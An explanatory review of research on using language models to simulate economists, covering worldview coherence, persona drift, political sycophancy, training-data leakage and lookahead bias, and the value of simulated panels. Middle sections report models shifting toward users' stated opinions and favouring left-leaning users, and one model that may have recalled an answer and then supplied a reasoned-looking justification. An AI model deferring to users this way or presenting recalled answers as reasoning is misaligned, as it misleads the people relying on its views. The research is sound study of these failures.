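A simulated monetarist can give a plausible answer to every question and still express a combination of views that no real monetarist holds. Matching real economists on each question separately doesn't prevent this, as the example of the stimulus and the minimum wage showed. Worldview coherence means that answers to related questions fit together as closely as a real adherent's do, but no more closely. However, researchers use "coherent" and "consistent" for several properties, and a simulation can have one without the others.

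### Four kinds of coherence

Answers are logically consistent if they don't contradict each other. They agree with a school's theory if each one follows from the school's doctrine. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse used the term "constraint" for a third property, how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Researchers usually measure it as the correlation between answers across many people. Answers are stable if they are the same late in a conversation as at the start, unless the respondent has a good reason to change them.

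The table shows how three invented simulations respond to five linked statements.

| Statement | Textbook monetarist | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money supply is a better guide to future spending than interest rates are | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Persistent inflation happens only when money grows faster than output | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Accepting higher inflation can keep unemployment permanently lower | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
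| Deficits cause persistent inflation even when money grows no faster than output | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| The central bank should make money grow at a fixed rate | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

(Monetarists reject the third statement because they think unemployment returns to its old level once people expect the higher inflation.)

Simulation A contradicts itself, because its second and fourth statements can't both be true. Simulation B is logically consistent, but its answers are those of a Keynesian from the 1960s. Simulation C is also consistent and differs from the textbook only on the fixed rule. A and C both match four of the textbook's five answers, so a score for agreement with the theory would rate them equally. But A isn't close to anyone's views, while C is close to what Friedman thought in 2006, when he accepted Greenspan's discretion.

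Any of the three could be stable or unstable. A might repeat its contradiction for fifty turns, while C might come to accept the third statement after a user complains about unemployment for long enough. Constraint doesn't apply to a single simulation, because measuring a correlation requires many respondents.

### Too much coherence

Suppose 100 real monetarists and 100 simulated ones respond to the statements about deficits and the fixed rule.

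| Gives the textbook answer on | Real monetarists | Simulated monetarists |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 75 |
| Deficits only | 15 | 0 |
| The rule only | 15 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 | 25 |

In both groups, 75 percent give the textbook answer on each statement. For two questions with two possible answers, the correlation is:

correlation = (both × neither − first only × second only) ÷ √(product of the four totals)

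The four totals are the numbers of monetarists who give and don't give the textbook answer on each statement, here 75, 25, 75 and 25. The correlation is 375 ÷ 1,875 = 0.2 for the real monetarists and 1,875 ÷ 1,875 = 1 for the simulated ones. A simulated monetarist's view on deficits therefore always predicts their view on the rule, but a fifth of the real monetarists who give the textbook answer on deficits reject the rule.

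Real adherents of a school are less coherent than its doctrine because they also respond to outside evidence, and may revise one opinion without revisiting the rest. A simulation that leaves these people out would omit, for example, a monetarist who blames inflation on money growth but prefers discretionary policy to fixed rules, and whose advice might be especially useful to a central bank. Caricature is one cause of the problem, because a model that bases every answer on the school's label gives answers that are too consistent with each other.

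Constraint between beliefs seems fairly weak among economists in general, since most of those in Van Gunten's 2011 data held only loosely related beliefs. Self-described monetarists may well have more coherent beliefs, but probably not perfectly coherent ones.

### Models that hold mixed views

Models with no assigned ideology are about as inconsistent as voters. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, told 31 models to pretend to be an American voter and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 people. The models gave strongly political answers that partly cancelled out in their overall leanings. A single model might answer to the left of strong Democrats on one question and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

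Most of the models were about as inconsistent as the median voter, which is realistic for a simulated voter. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 20 percent of voters held ideologically consistent views. The same mixture of views would be unrealistic in a simulated member of Congress, because the two parties' real votes hardly overlapped on the main partisan scale. A similar amount of inconsistency also doesn't show that the models combined opinions in the same way as voters.

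Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Testing Conviction*, tested whether models keep their positions after reading arguments. They used 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz, and 12 models, most of them small. Eight models leaned left and four leaned right, three of these because the researchers had trained them on partisan text. Each model gave its opinion of a statement before and after reading a supporting or opposing argument written by another model. The researchers called a position "true" if it stayed the same and "performative" if it changed.

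With no persona assigned, 52 percent of the left-leaning models' positions and 42 percent of the right-leaning models' positions were performative. The left-leaning models also had true right-leaning positions on 11 percent of the statements.

When the left-leaning models had to answer as a right-leaning person, an average of 47 percent of their true left-leaning positions stayed the same. Only 7 percent became true right-leaning positions, and the rest became positions that changed under argument. The persona therefore rarely led these models to a right-leaning view that they could maintain in a debate.

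The paper's abstract gives a more favorable impression. It reports that 95 percent of left-leaning models and 89 percent of right-leaning models behaved consistently, but these figures are the percentages of statements on which the best model on each side was consistent. The full range was 58 to 95 percent for left-leaning models and 63 to 89 percent for right-leaning ones. A model counted as inconsistent only if it held a true left-leaning position under one persona and a true right-leaning position under another, which would be a success for someone who wants a model to simulate both sides.

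Kabir and colleagues collected ten replies to each statement and measured how much their meaning varied. Positions with more varied replies were more likely to change under argument. For the best model, a performative position had more varied replies than a true one 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A user could ask a simulated monetarist the same question ten times and compare the answers before relying on them.

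### Adopting beliefs or imitating them

Further training may give a model firmer positions than a label does. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos trained three small models to represent five American political positions, from progressive left to conservative right. The training material included politicians' statements, party manifestos and bills before Congress. They then had the models rank political statements, take political quizzes and decide whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills.

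On the Political Compass's economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive-left and centrist versions were 2.4 points apart when the researchers used only a prompt, and 7.4 points apart after training. Adding the prompt to the trained models made little difference. Neighboring positions remained hard to separate. After training, the progressive-left version was about one point from the ordinary left-wing version, a gap consistent with chance (p = 0.52).

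The shift appeared in several kinds of task, which suggests that the models had learned more than a few phrases. However, Paschalides and colleagues didn't argue with the models or check whether the models' reasons supported their answers, so the question in the title remains open. The trouble with neighboring positions could also arise in economics, where it is much harder to tell an older monetarist like Meltzer from a market monetarist like Sumner than to tell a monetarist from a socialist.

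### Does a model store a school as a connected whole?

If a model stores a school's views as a connected whole, teaching it some of them should change its answers about the others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* comes closest to testing this. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced version. The answers were in dry academic prose, kept to economics and named no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each version and asked the copies about other subjects. Another model scored every reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

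The table shows how much the average score changed after training. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
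| Hobbies and practical skills | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The slant spread to all ten political and cultural subjects tested, and more weakly to everyday matters such as food. Judges from other companies scored the replies almost identically. The effect was much smaller in Google's Gemma 3 12B, where the average shifts were −0.04 and +0.09.

The researchers also tried putting five of the training answers in the prompt instead of training the model on them. On economics, this changed GPT-4.1's replies about as much as training did. On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples shifted the replies to the left by 0.12 to 0.19, but right-leaning examples had little consistent effect. Describing an economist in the prompt strongly changed the tone of the replies but changed their underlying ideology less coherently.

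GPT-4.1 evidently connects economic opinions with a broader set of views than those of an economic school. Training it on answers that preferred country music also shifted its views on criminal justice by −0.30, while training it on answers that preferred pop, indie and hip-hop shifted them by +0.20. No economic theory explains this link. The researchers suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then replies as that person on everything. Some of the links may be purely verbal. When asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the copy trained on right-leaning economics chose options like "right" and "clockwise" 54 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent before training and 42 percent for the left-leaning copy.

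A simulated monetarist built this way could therefore be too coherent across subjects. Friedman argued for decades that drugs should be legal, so a model that moved to the right on criminal justice because of his economic writings would misrepresent him. The researchers didn't compare the replies with real economists' views, so it is unclear whether the spread is excessive for right-leaning economists in general.

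The experiment also can't show whether the model connects monetarist ideas to each other, because the right-leaning answers combined several schools. A better test would train a model only on the textbook answers about money and inflation. If the model connects monetarist ideas, its answers about unemployment, deficits and the fixed money-growth rule should also change, while its views on criminal justice should stay the same. If all its answers move to the right, it has learned conservatism instead.

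### Long conversations

A model can start with a coherent set of assigned views and gradually lose it during a long conversation. This is called persona drift. One proposed explanation is that the persona prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model takes into account.

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help in others, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The models stayed in character less as both kinds of conversation went on, especially when the user asked for help. Their answers to a personality test also became more like their answers without a persona. Every conversation fit in the model's context window, so the models weren't losing the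 start of the text.

By analogy, a model simulating a monetarist should stay in character longer when interviewed about monetarism than when drafting a policy memo as an assistant. As the persona fades, the assistant's usual hedging would probably return. Models can also drift away from their default behavior. Lu and colleagues found that models with no assigned role stayed close to it when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI.

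More recent models drift too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models. Each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about school in 28-message conversations. After every four messages, four models rated the symptoms visible in the latest part on a scale from 0 to 54. The researchers compared several ways of reminding the model of its role.

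| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two fixed sentences, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full persona description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| A correction tailored to what had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

In the last method, another model compared the student's recent behavior with its initial behavior and wrote specific instructions whenever that behavior had changed too much. This timing worked no better than a fixed schedule when the reminder was generic, so the benefit probably came from the content of the instructions.

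These figures may exaggerate the loss of the persona. A real student might also describe several symptoms at first and then talk about other things. An economist's views might last longer because each new question about interest rates brings them up again.

Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered in character when asked directly, even though their spontaneous behavior had drifted. Repeating the same questions at intervals, the obvious way to measure drift, could therefore miss it. *SPASM* (2026) uses this method and measures how far the meaning of each answer has moved from the first. A simulated monetarist could pass such a test on all five statements even if its policy memos no longer contained any monetarism, so researchers should also check its ordinary replies.

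### Giving in to the user

A simulated worldview can drift even when no one disagrees with the model. Disagreement can also cause drift, for a different reason: assistants tend to adopt the opinions of the person they are talking to.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both sides of a policy question. Thirteen models commented on each item, with and without a paragraph in which the user argued for one side. The paragraph used only evidence from the item, so it gave the model no new facts. Three models, two of them among the thirteen, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The difference between the scores with and without the paragraph showed how far the user's opinion had moved the model.

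Five of the models also did the task with an assigned political persona. The persona changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far it then moved towards the user's opinion. Suppose an ordinary assistant moves from 0 to −3 when talking to a user on the left. A simulated conservative might move from +4 to about +1. If someone consulted it for a contrary view, much of the disagreement would disappear once they stated their own opinion.

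*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* examined five-turn debates with models, nearly 150,000 of them with simulated users. Models accepted a user's arguments more often as the debate went on. They were also more receptive to left-leaning users, even when users on the left and the right defended the same position. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because it extends the power of the state. These models had no assigned persona, but the results from Fu and colleagues suggest that a persona might not have kept them from being swayed.

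Arguing with other models may also make a model's persona less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which this happened when personas in a group were instructed to debate.

Training can help a model keep its persona longer. Abdulhai and others, cited by Leins and colleagues, rewarded a model for staying consistent with its persona over many turns, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55 percent. Leins and colleagues also cite a method that changes the model's internal calculations so that the persona prompt always gets a minimum share of its attention. Both methods require access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have. Rewarding consistency could also teach the model to ignore good arguments.

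### Changing one's mind for a reason

Real experts change their minds, and an economist who never responded to evidence would be a poor adviser. Kabir and colleagues nevertheless count every change under argument as a sign of a shallow position. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, argue that simulated people don't need to be perfectly consistent, but should revise their beliefs when a relevant assumption changes, and that an observer should be able to trace the revision to that change. This is a position rather than a tested method, but it suggests how to tell a justified change from drift.

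Suppose a simulated monetarist has agreed that money should grow at a fixed rate and that persistent inflation happens only when money grows faster than output.

| What happens next | View on the fixed rule | View on inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies figures showing that velocity has become erratic | May change | Should stay |
| The user objects three times without giving a reason | Should stay | Should stay |
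| The user asks for help with twenty unrelated tasks | Should stay | Should stay |

The first case resembles what Friedman did when he gave up on money-growth targets but kept his theory of inflation. Erratic velocity undermines the argument for a fixed rule, because steady money growth would no longer produce steady spending. But it doesn't show that inflation can persist without money growth. If the simulation dropped both views, or dropped the rule without mentioning velocity, that would suggest drift or deference to the user.

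Researchers could measure the difference by adding a control:

effect of the evidence = change after a relevant argument − change after an equally long objection with no new evidence

They could also have users with different politics present the same argument, word for word. Whether the argument justifies a change of view shouldn't depend on who presents it, unless that person's expertise is itself evidence.

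These tests show whether a change is reasonable, but not whether a real monetarist would have made it. Researchers could adapt the method in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), in which a model takes the place of someone who posted an opinion on a forum, reads a challenger's reply and decides whether it has changed their view. The model's decisions can then be compared with people's own. Researchers could give real and simulated monetarists the same argument about velocity and compare their responses. If some of the real monetarists refused to change their minds despite good evidence, a faithful simulation of them would have to refuse too.

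## Testing on questions from after the training cutoff

A simulated economist may match the Clark Center's past polls by inferring what economists would say or by repeating results from its training data. Researchers call it leakage when the training data contains a test's answers or text that reveals them.

Leakage is harmless for some purposes, such as simulating monetarist doctrine, where the model should remember what monetarists wrote. But most people who consult simulated economists have a new question, like whether their country should adopt a particular tariff, and a model's recall of old polls is little evidence of how well it will answer that question.

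Text about later events can also distort a simulation, even if it never mentions the survey, a problem economists call lookahead bias. A model simulating the Allan Meltzer of 2009, who feared severe inflation, was probably trained on text about the decade of low inflation that followed, and may make his warnings more cautious than they were.

### When a test is fair

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) say that a test must have "no training leakage" to show how well a model predicts. The simplest way to meet this condition is to use test material that was not in the training data. The condition also allows some overlap, as long as the overlap doesn't change the model's measured accuracy.

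Suppose that half of the questions a researcher cares about were in the training data. The model is wrong on 10 percent of those and on 40 percent of the others, so its true error is 25 percent. But the researcher takes most of the test questions from an old archive, and 80 percent of them were in the training data. The measured error is then only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 percent. With the questions sorted into "seen" and "unseen", the distortion is:

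measured error − true error = sum over the two kinds of (share of all questions) × (share of the test ÷ share of all questions − 1) × error

= 0.5 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5 − 1) × 10 + 0.5 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5 − 1) × 40 = 3 − 12 = −9 percentage points

The condition holds if this sum is zero. For a researcher who cares only about future questions, the archive is even more misleading, because the expected error is 40 percent.

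Test questions drawn at random from a known collection meet the condition. But the result reflects the model's performance on the whole collection, including any polls it has memorized. Unpublished records, such as the finance chiefs' answers that Graham and colleagues used, are more useful.

Ludwig and colleagues found clear signs of memorization in GPT-4o. They gave the model the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress, dating from 1973 to 2016, and it completed 344 of them word for word. The model also predicted whether a bill would pass the House with 91.2 percent accuracy, but this isn't further evidence of memorization. Only 7.4 percent of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6 percent of the time.

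Ludwig and colleagues also require a small sample of real people's answers when a model simulates survey respondents. Researchers use this sample to measure and correct the model's errors. The simulated answers can make the resulting estimate more precise, but they can't replace the sample.

### Telling the model that it is an earlier date

The easiest precaution is to tell the model that it is, for example, May 2005 and that it must ignore any information about later events. The prompts in both the American and the European simulations of professional forecasters included a date.

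This precaution doesn't seem to work well. When Ludwig and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore information from after each bill's introduction, it still completed 330 descriptions exactly. With financial headlines from 2019, the instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. The bill test is a little unfair, because a bill's text already exists on the day it is introduced, so reciting it arguably doesn't violate the instruction.

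A study by Sarkar and Vafa, which Ludwig and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. They had Llama 2 predict companies' risks from conference calls held between September and November 2019, and the model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites the same study among those suggesting that lookahead bias can survive prompts meant to prevent it.

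*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a way to check whether a model obeys such an instruction. The two Bank of Russia economists give a model some economic statistics and ask it to forecast a variable, such as the Federal Reserve's interest rate, a year ahead. They then repeat the request with the same statistics but a false date, long after the model's release. The table shows the two versions of their test applied to statistics from 2005.

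| | Date stated in the prompt | Model may use knowledge up to |
|---|---|---|
| Test I, real date | May 2005 | May 2002 |
| Test I, fake date | Long after the model's release | May 2002 |
| Test II, real date | May 2005 | May 2005 |
| Test II, fake date | Long after the model's release | May 2005 |

In the first test, a model that used no information from after May 2002 should give the same forecasts for both dates, since it has the same information each time. A difference suggests lookahead bias.

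The second test checks for what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model asked about 2005 can draw on far more information about that year than the prompt contains, including speeches, policy announcements and the mood of the time. It has no such background for years after its release. A test on past years can therefore overstate how well the model will forecast future years, even if no outcomes leak. But if a model has failed the first test, a difference in the second could come from either bias.

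None of the tested models passed either test. In one published example, Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, had to forecast the Federal Reserve's rate for May 2006 using only knowledge from before May 2002 and a few figures for 2005. It cited the rate rises of 1994 and 1999, reasoned that quarter-point rises at eight meetings would add up to two points, and forecast 5 percent, which was the Fed's actual target that month. The model may have reasoned its way to that figure, or it may have remembered the answer and supplied a suitable argument. Readers can't tell which from its explanation alone.

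A failure doesn't prove lookahead bias beyond doubt. A sensible forecaster whose knowledge ended in 2002 might trust old patterns less thirty years later than three years later, and so forecast differently for the two dates. Eliseev and Seleznev also warn that a model can pass both tests and still be biased. A researcher simulating monetarists as of 1975 could still use the same method, and a model that failed would need a better safeguard than an instruction.

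### Models trained only on earlier text

A more reliable safeguard is to train a model only on text written up to the date in question. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, did this with two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. They used ChronoBERT to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news and measured the resulting portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is its return above a safe investment divided by the volatility of that return. The ratio was close to what leading models with no date limit achieved, so the researchers conclude that lookahead bias was modest in this task.

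*DatedGPT* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its twelve models have yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and each was trained on about 100 billion words and word fragments. Tests of how well each model predicted text from different years confirmed that its knowledge stopped at the cutoff. On 61,000 sets of company headlines, models whose training data covered the outcome period gained a premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because lookahead bias varies between models and tasks, as He and colleagues point out. Neither study measured opinions, so both are only indirect evidence about simulated economists.

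Not all of these early models could follow instructions, but some later ones can. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes one whose training text, including its instruction-following examples, stops at 1999. Such a model could simulate an economist of that year without drawing on information about the 2008 financial crisis.

The main weakness of date-limited models is their small size. The *DatedGPT* models have 1.3 billion parameters, and Eliseev and Seleznev describe date-limited models as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. If such a model simulated a monetarist badly, the researcher wouldn't know whether it lacked later knowledge or lacked ability. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* suggests comparing the date-limited model with an ordinary model of similar size, which helps isolate the effect of the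 later text. However, this comparison only shows how much a small model gains from leakage, and larger models may memorize more. Each new cutoff also requires another round of data collection and training.

### Questions asked after the cutoff

Researchers can avoid both problems by waiting for new surveys. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) used a version of GPT-3.5 with a cutoff of September 2021, just before inflation surged in the United Kingdom. The three Bank of England researchers gave the model traits of real respondents to the bank's household surveys of November 2022 and February 2023, such as age, income and housing, and had it answer as those people. The prompt also gave recent price rises, which in the second survey included 17 percent for food and about 88 percent for energy. To check for leakage, they asked the model factual questions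 about the period after its cutoff and repeated them until December 2025, and the answers stayed the same.

The simulated households tracked the survey's overall results fairly well at short horizons, and the model reproduced several known differences between social groups. But its answers matched those of individual respondents only weakly. Anesti and colleagues adjusted the model's temperature using the November survey and tested it on the February one. The February survey was new to the model, but the situation was not very different, since overall inflation was almost the same in both (9.3 and 9.2 percent).

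The main obstacle to testing simulated economists this way is the small number of new questions, which also weakened the search in *Silicon Experts* for a jump in error at the cutoff. The Clark Center usually asks only about 31 questions in six months. If a model with a six-month-old cutoff matched the economists on 60 percent of them, the margin of error would be roughly 17 percentage points. By the time enough new polls exist, developers will probably have replaced the model.

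The training cutoff can be hard to establish. A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff, so Eliseev and Seleznev use the release date instead. The release date can also be unreliable for closed models, because their developers may continue training them without saying so. Ludwig and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4o's results for the same prompt changed from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change. An open model's published weights don't change, so its training data can't include events after their release.

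A model with web search is no longer limited by its training cutoff and may find the poll it is supposed to predict. Restricting the search to pages from before the poll helps, but websites update old pages, and search engines may rank a page highly because of what happened later. Turning search off puts the model at a disadvantage, because the real panelists can look things up. It would be fairer to turn search off and give the model a fixed set of documents from before the poll.

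### Predictions registered before the survey

Training data can't contain answers that don't exist yet. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports a case from August 2026 in which researchers had GPT-4's predictions months before anyone answered the questionnaire. The training data may still have included answers to similar questions, so a good result doesn't show that the model could predict opinions on an unfamiliar subject.

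To test a simulation of economists, a researcher would run it after the Clark Center had written a question but before the panelists replied. The researcher would need to keep the predictions secret, because they might influence panelists who read them. The researcher could publish a cryptographic hash of the predictions, a short code that doesn't reveal them but lets anyone check later that nobody has altered them.

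The researcher should also register the model, the prompt and the scoring rule. Otherwise they could run twenty prompts, wait for the poll and report the one that happened to fit. This method is slow and also has few questions to use, but it is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on knowing what was in the training data.

### Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters

The simulation by Hansen and colleagues shows how hard it is to rule out leakage in a study of past years. Its descriptions of the real participants included their education, jobs, graduation year, country of origin (sometimes inferred from the location of their high school) and whether they used Twitter.

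GPT-4o mini then answered as each of these people in every quarterly survey from 1999 to 2023. The prompt included the human panel's previous median forecasts and economic data as they stood at the time, before later revisions. The model forecast more than 20 variables for the current quarter and the next four.

The simulated panel's median forecasts were often more accurate than the human panel's. For unemployment and real GDP, they were closer to the outcome in 63 to 81 percent of surveys, depending on the horizon. The gains were often small. A year ahead, for example, the simulated panel's average error for unemployment was 0.91 percentage points, and the human panel's was 0.94.

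The evidence on spread is harder to interpret. For inflation in the next quarter, the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts was 0.57 percentage points larger than that of the human forecasts, and for unemployment it was 0.15 points smaller. These figures appear to pool forecasts from all 25 years. If so, they mix disagreement among forecasters with changes in the economy over time. In plots of single quarters, the two panels' unemployment forecasts had almost the same distribution in the third quarter of 2008 but differed noticeably in the second quarter of 2020.

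Hansen and colleagues gave the model only data available at the time and took three other precautions against leakage. They told it to ignore later information, separately asked it to recall the true figures, and tested it on 2024, which is after its knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The table shows average errors for forecasts one quarter ahead, first for the simulated panel and then for the human panel. In the last column, a value of 1 means the recalled figures were as accurate as the model's forecasts for the current quarter.

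| | 1999–2023 | 2024 | Error of recalled figures ÷ error of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (points) | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 1.03 |
| Consumer price inflation (points) | 2.36 / 2.14 | 1.25 / 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Three-month interest rate (points) | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Real GDP ($ billion) | 170 / 209 | 138 / 152 | 38.04 |

On average across all the variables, the errors in the recalled figures were nearly 17 times as large as those in the forecasts, and Hansen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model wasn't remembering outcomes. But the average is high mainly because of variables such as real GDP, whose level depends on which year's prices the statisticians use. For unemployment, inflation and interest rates, the model recalled the figures about as accurately as it forecast them when given all the data. Knowing that a deep recession followed the autumn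 of 2008 could also help the model, even if it didn't remember any of the figures.

The results for 2024 are consistent with leakage in the earlier years. In forecasts one quarter ahead, the simulated panel had the smaller error on 16 of 22 variables in 1999–2023, but on only 7 of 22 in 2024. As Hansen and colleagues acknowledge, the drop could easily be chance, because there are so few quarters to compare.

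Some of the 2024 figures also look wrong. For the current quarter, the simulated panel has an error of 0.00 on eight variables and of $0.12 billion on real GDP, compared with $118 billion for the human panel. No forecaster could be that precise, so the true values probably got into the prompts or the scoring. Hansen and colleagues also report that the best simulated forecasters generally beat the best human ones in 2024, but the errors they list for the best humans in the current and next quarter are identical to those for the human median, so the comparison doesn't seem to test that claim properly.

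The later rounds in *Prompting for Policy* are somewhat better evidence that a model can forecast as well as professional forecasters after its training cutoff, but there are also few of them.

### Predicting experiments on the public

The strongest results on unseen material come from a study of ordinary Americans. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. In such an experiment, randomly chosen groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. The effect of a message is the difference between the groups' average answers. GPT-4 received descriptions of respondents and the text of each message, and estimated the respondents' answers.

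In the working paper, the predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. The version that *Nature* published in 2026, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The model was about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. Correlations were again high for studies that weren't public by the model's cutoff, so memorized results can't explain most of its success.

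The model was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is double the true value. Correlations were lower in a second collection, which had 15 very large studies and 606 effects, but were still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

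An earlier test by Lehr and colleagues (2024) had less success with new material. ChatGPT could simulate known results but did poorly at predicting highly novel data. It is unclear how much of the difference between this test and the later work comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

Predicting how a message changes the public's views differs from predicting experts' opinions, partly because an effect is a difference between two averages, so some errors cancel. If GPT-4 overestimates support for a policy by 10 points in every group of Americans, its estimate of a message's effect can still be exactly right. A user who asks what economists think of a policy needs the level of support, so a 10-point error would remain.

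The prompt in the experiments also contained the relevant information, which was the message that participants had read. An economist answering a question about this year's tariffs may draw on a paper from last month or data released yesterday. A model whose training data ended a year ago has neither unless someone provides them.

Finally, averaging over thousands of people removes individual quirks, but a panel of forty economists is small enough for two or three unusual members to change the result. Economists' published arguments might make their individual answers easier to predict, but the experiments on the public measured group averages, so they provide no evidence either way.

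### Two kinds of later truth

Researchers who wait for new data can compare a simulation with what the experts went on to say or with what happened in the economy. These give two different errors:

error as a simulation = |simulated forecast − the experts' own forecast|

error as a forecast = |simulated forecast − the outcome|

Suppose professional forecasters expect an interest rate of 1 percent next year, and it turns out to be 0.1 percent. If a simulated panel predicts 0.1 percent, its forecast is correct, but its error as a simulation is 0.9 percentage points, because an accurate simulation would have predicted 1 percent, as the forecasters did.

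Something similar happened in the simulation by Hansen and colleagues. While short-term interest rates were near zero after the financial crisis, human forecasters kept expecting them to rise within a year. The simulated forecasters predicted that rates would stay near zero, and were right until the Federal Reserve began raising them in 2015. Hansen and colleagues suggest that language models can extract useful information from human forecasts while avoiding human biases. The model may instead have learned from its training data how long rates stayed low. Either way, it did not reproduce this repeated mistake, so it would have misled anyone using it to study human forecasters' expectations.

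The simulated British households had a similar fault. Anesti and colleagues found that the simulated households' answers for different groups were closer to official inflation statistics than the real households' answers were. They warn that a model may match the survey or the statistics, but not both, and that the choice should depend on the purpose.

If the experts' answers leaked into the training data, the simulation looks more faithful to them than it is. If the outcomes leaked, the simulation looks like a better forecaster than it is, but it also becomes less faithful on questions the experts got wrong. So if a simulated panel consistently beats the experts it simulates in the years its training data covers, there is some reason to suspect lookahead bias.

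## How much several simulated experts add to one

Someone who doubts one simulated economist's answer can simulate fifteen economists and average their answers. With real experts this often helps, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. But fifteen simulated economists may all make the same mistake, and then their average is no better than any one answer.

### The effective number of members

Suppose several experts estimate next year's inflation. Each estimate is the true figure plus an error. Over many questions the errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is every member's own variance plus the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. For the average of n estimates, this gives:

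variance of the average error = (n × σ² + n × (n − 1) × ρσ²) ÷ n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

If the errors were independent, the average of m estimates would have an error variance of σ² ÷ m. The effective number of members is the m at which the two variances are equal:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation of errors | 5 members | 15 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 1,000 |
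| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.37 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

As a panel grows, its effective number of members approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors. Beyond a certain size, making the members less alike therefore helps more than adding members. The average of fifteen independent members' estimates would have a typical error 74 percent smaller than one member's. The reduction falls to 36 percent at a correlation of 0.37 and 18 percent at 0.65.

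How much a majority vote helps depends on whether its members make the same errors. If fifteen members are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 79 percent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, the same as a single member. Voting makes accuracy worse when independent members are each right only 40 percent of the time, because the majority is then right 21 percent of the time.

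Gürdal and Torul found the correlation of 0.65 between the votes of two language models and the correlation of 0.37 between the votes of two economists. These are only stand-ins, because the formula requires correlations of errors. Two experts who were always right, for example, would vote identically without making any errors. If the truth accounts for half of the variance in votes, two models whose votes correlate at 0.65 would have errors that correlate at (0.65 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.3, and fifteen such models would be worth 2.9 independent members.

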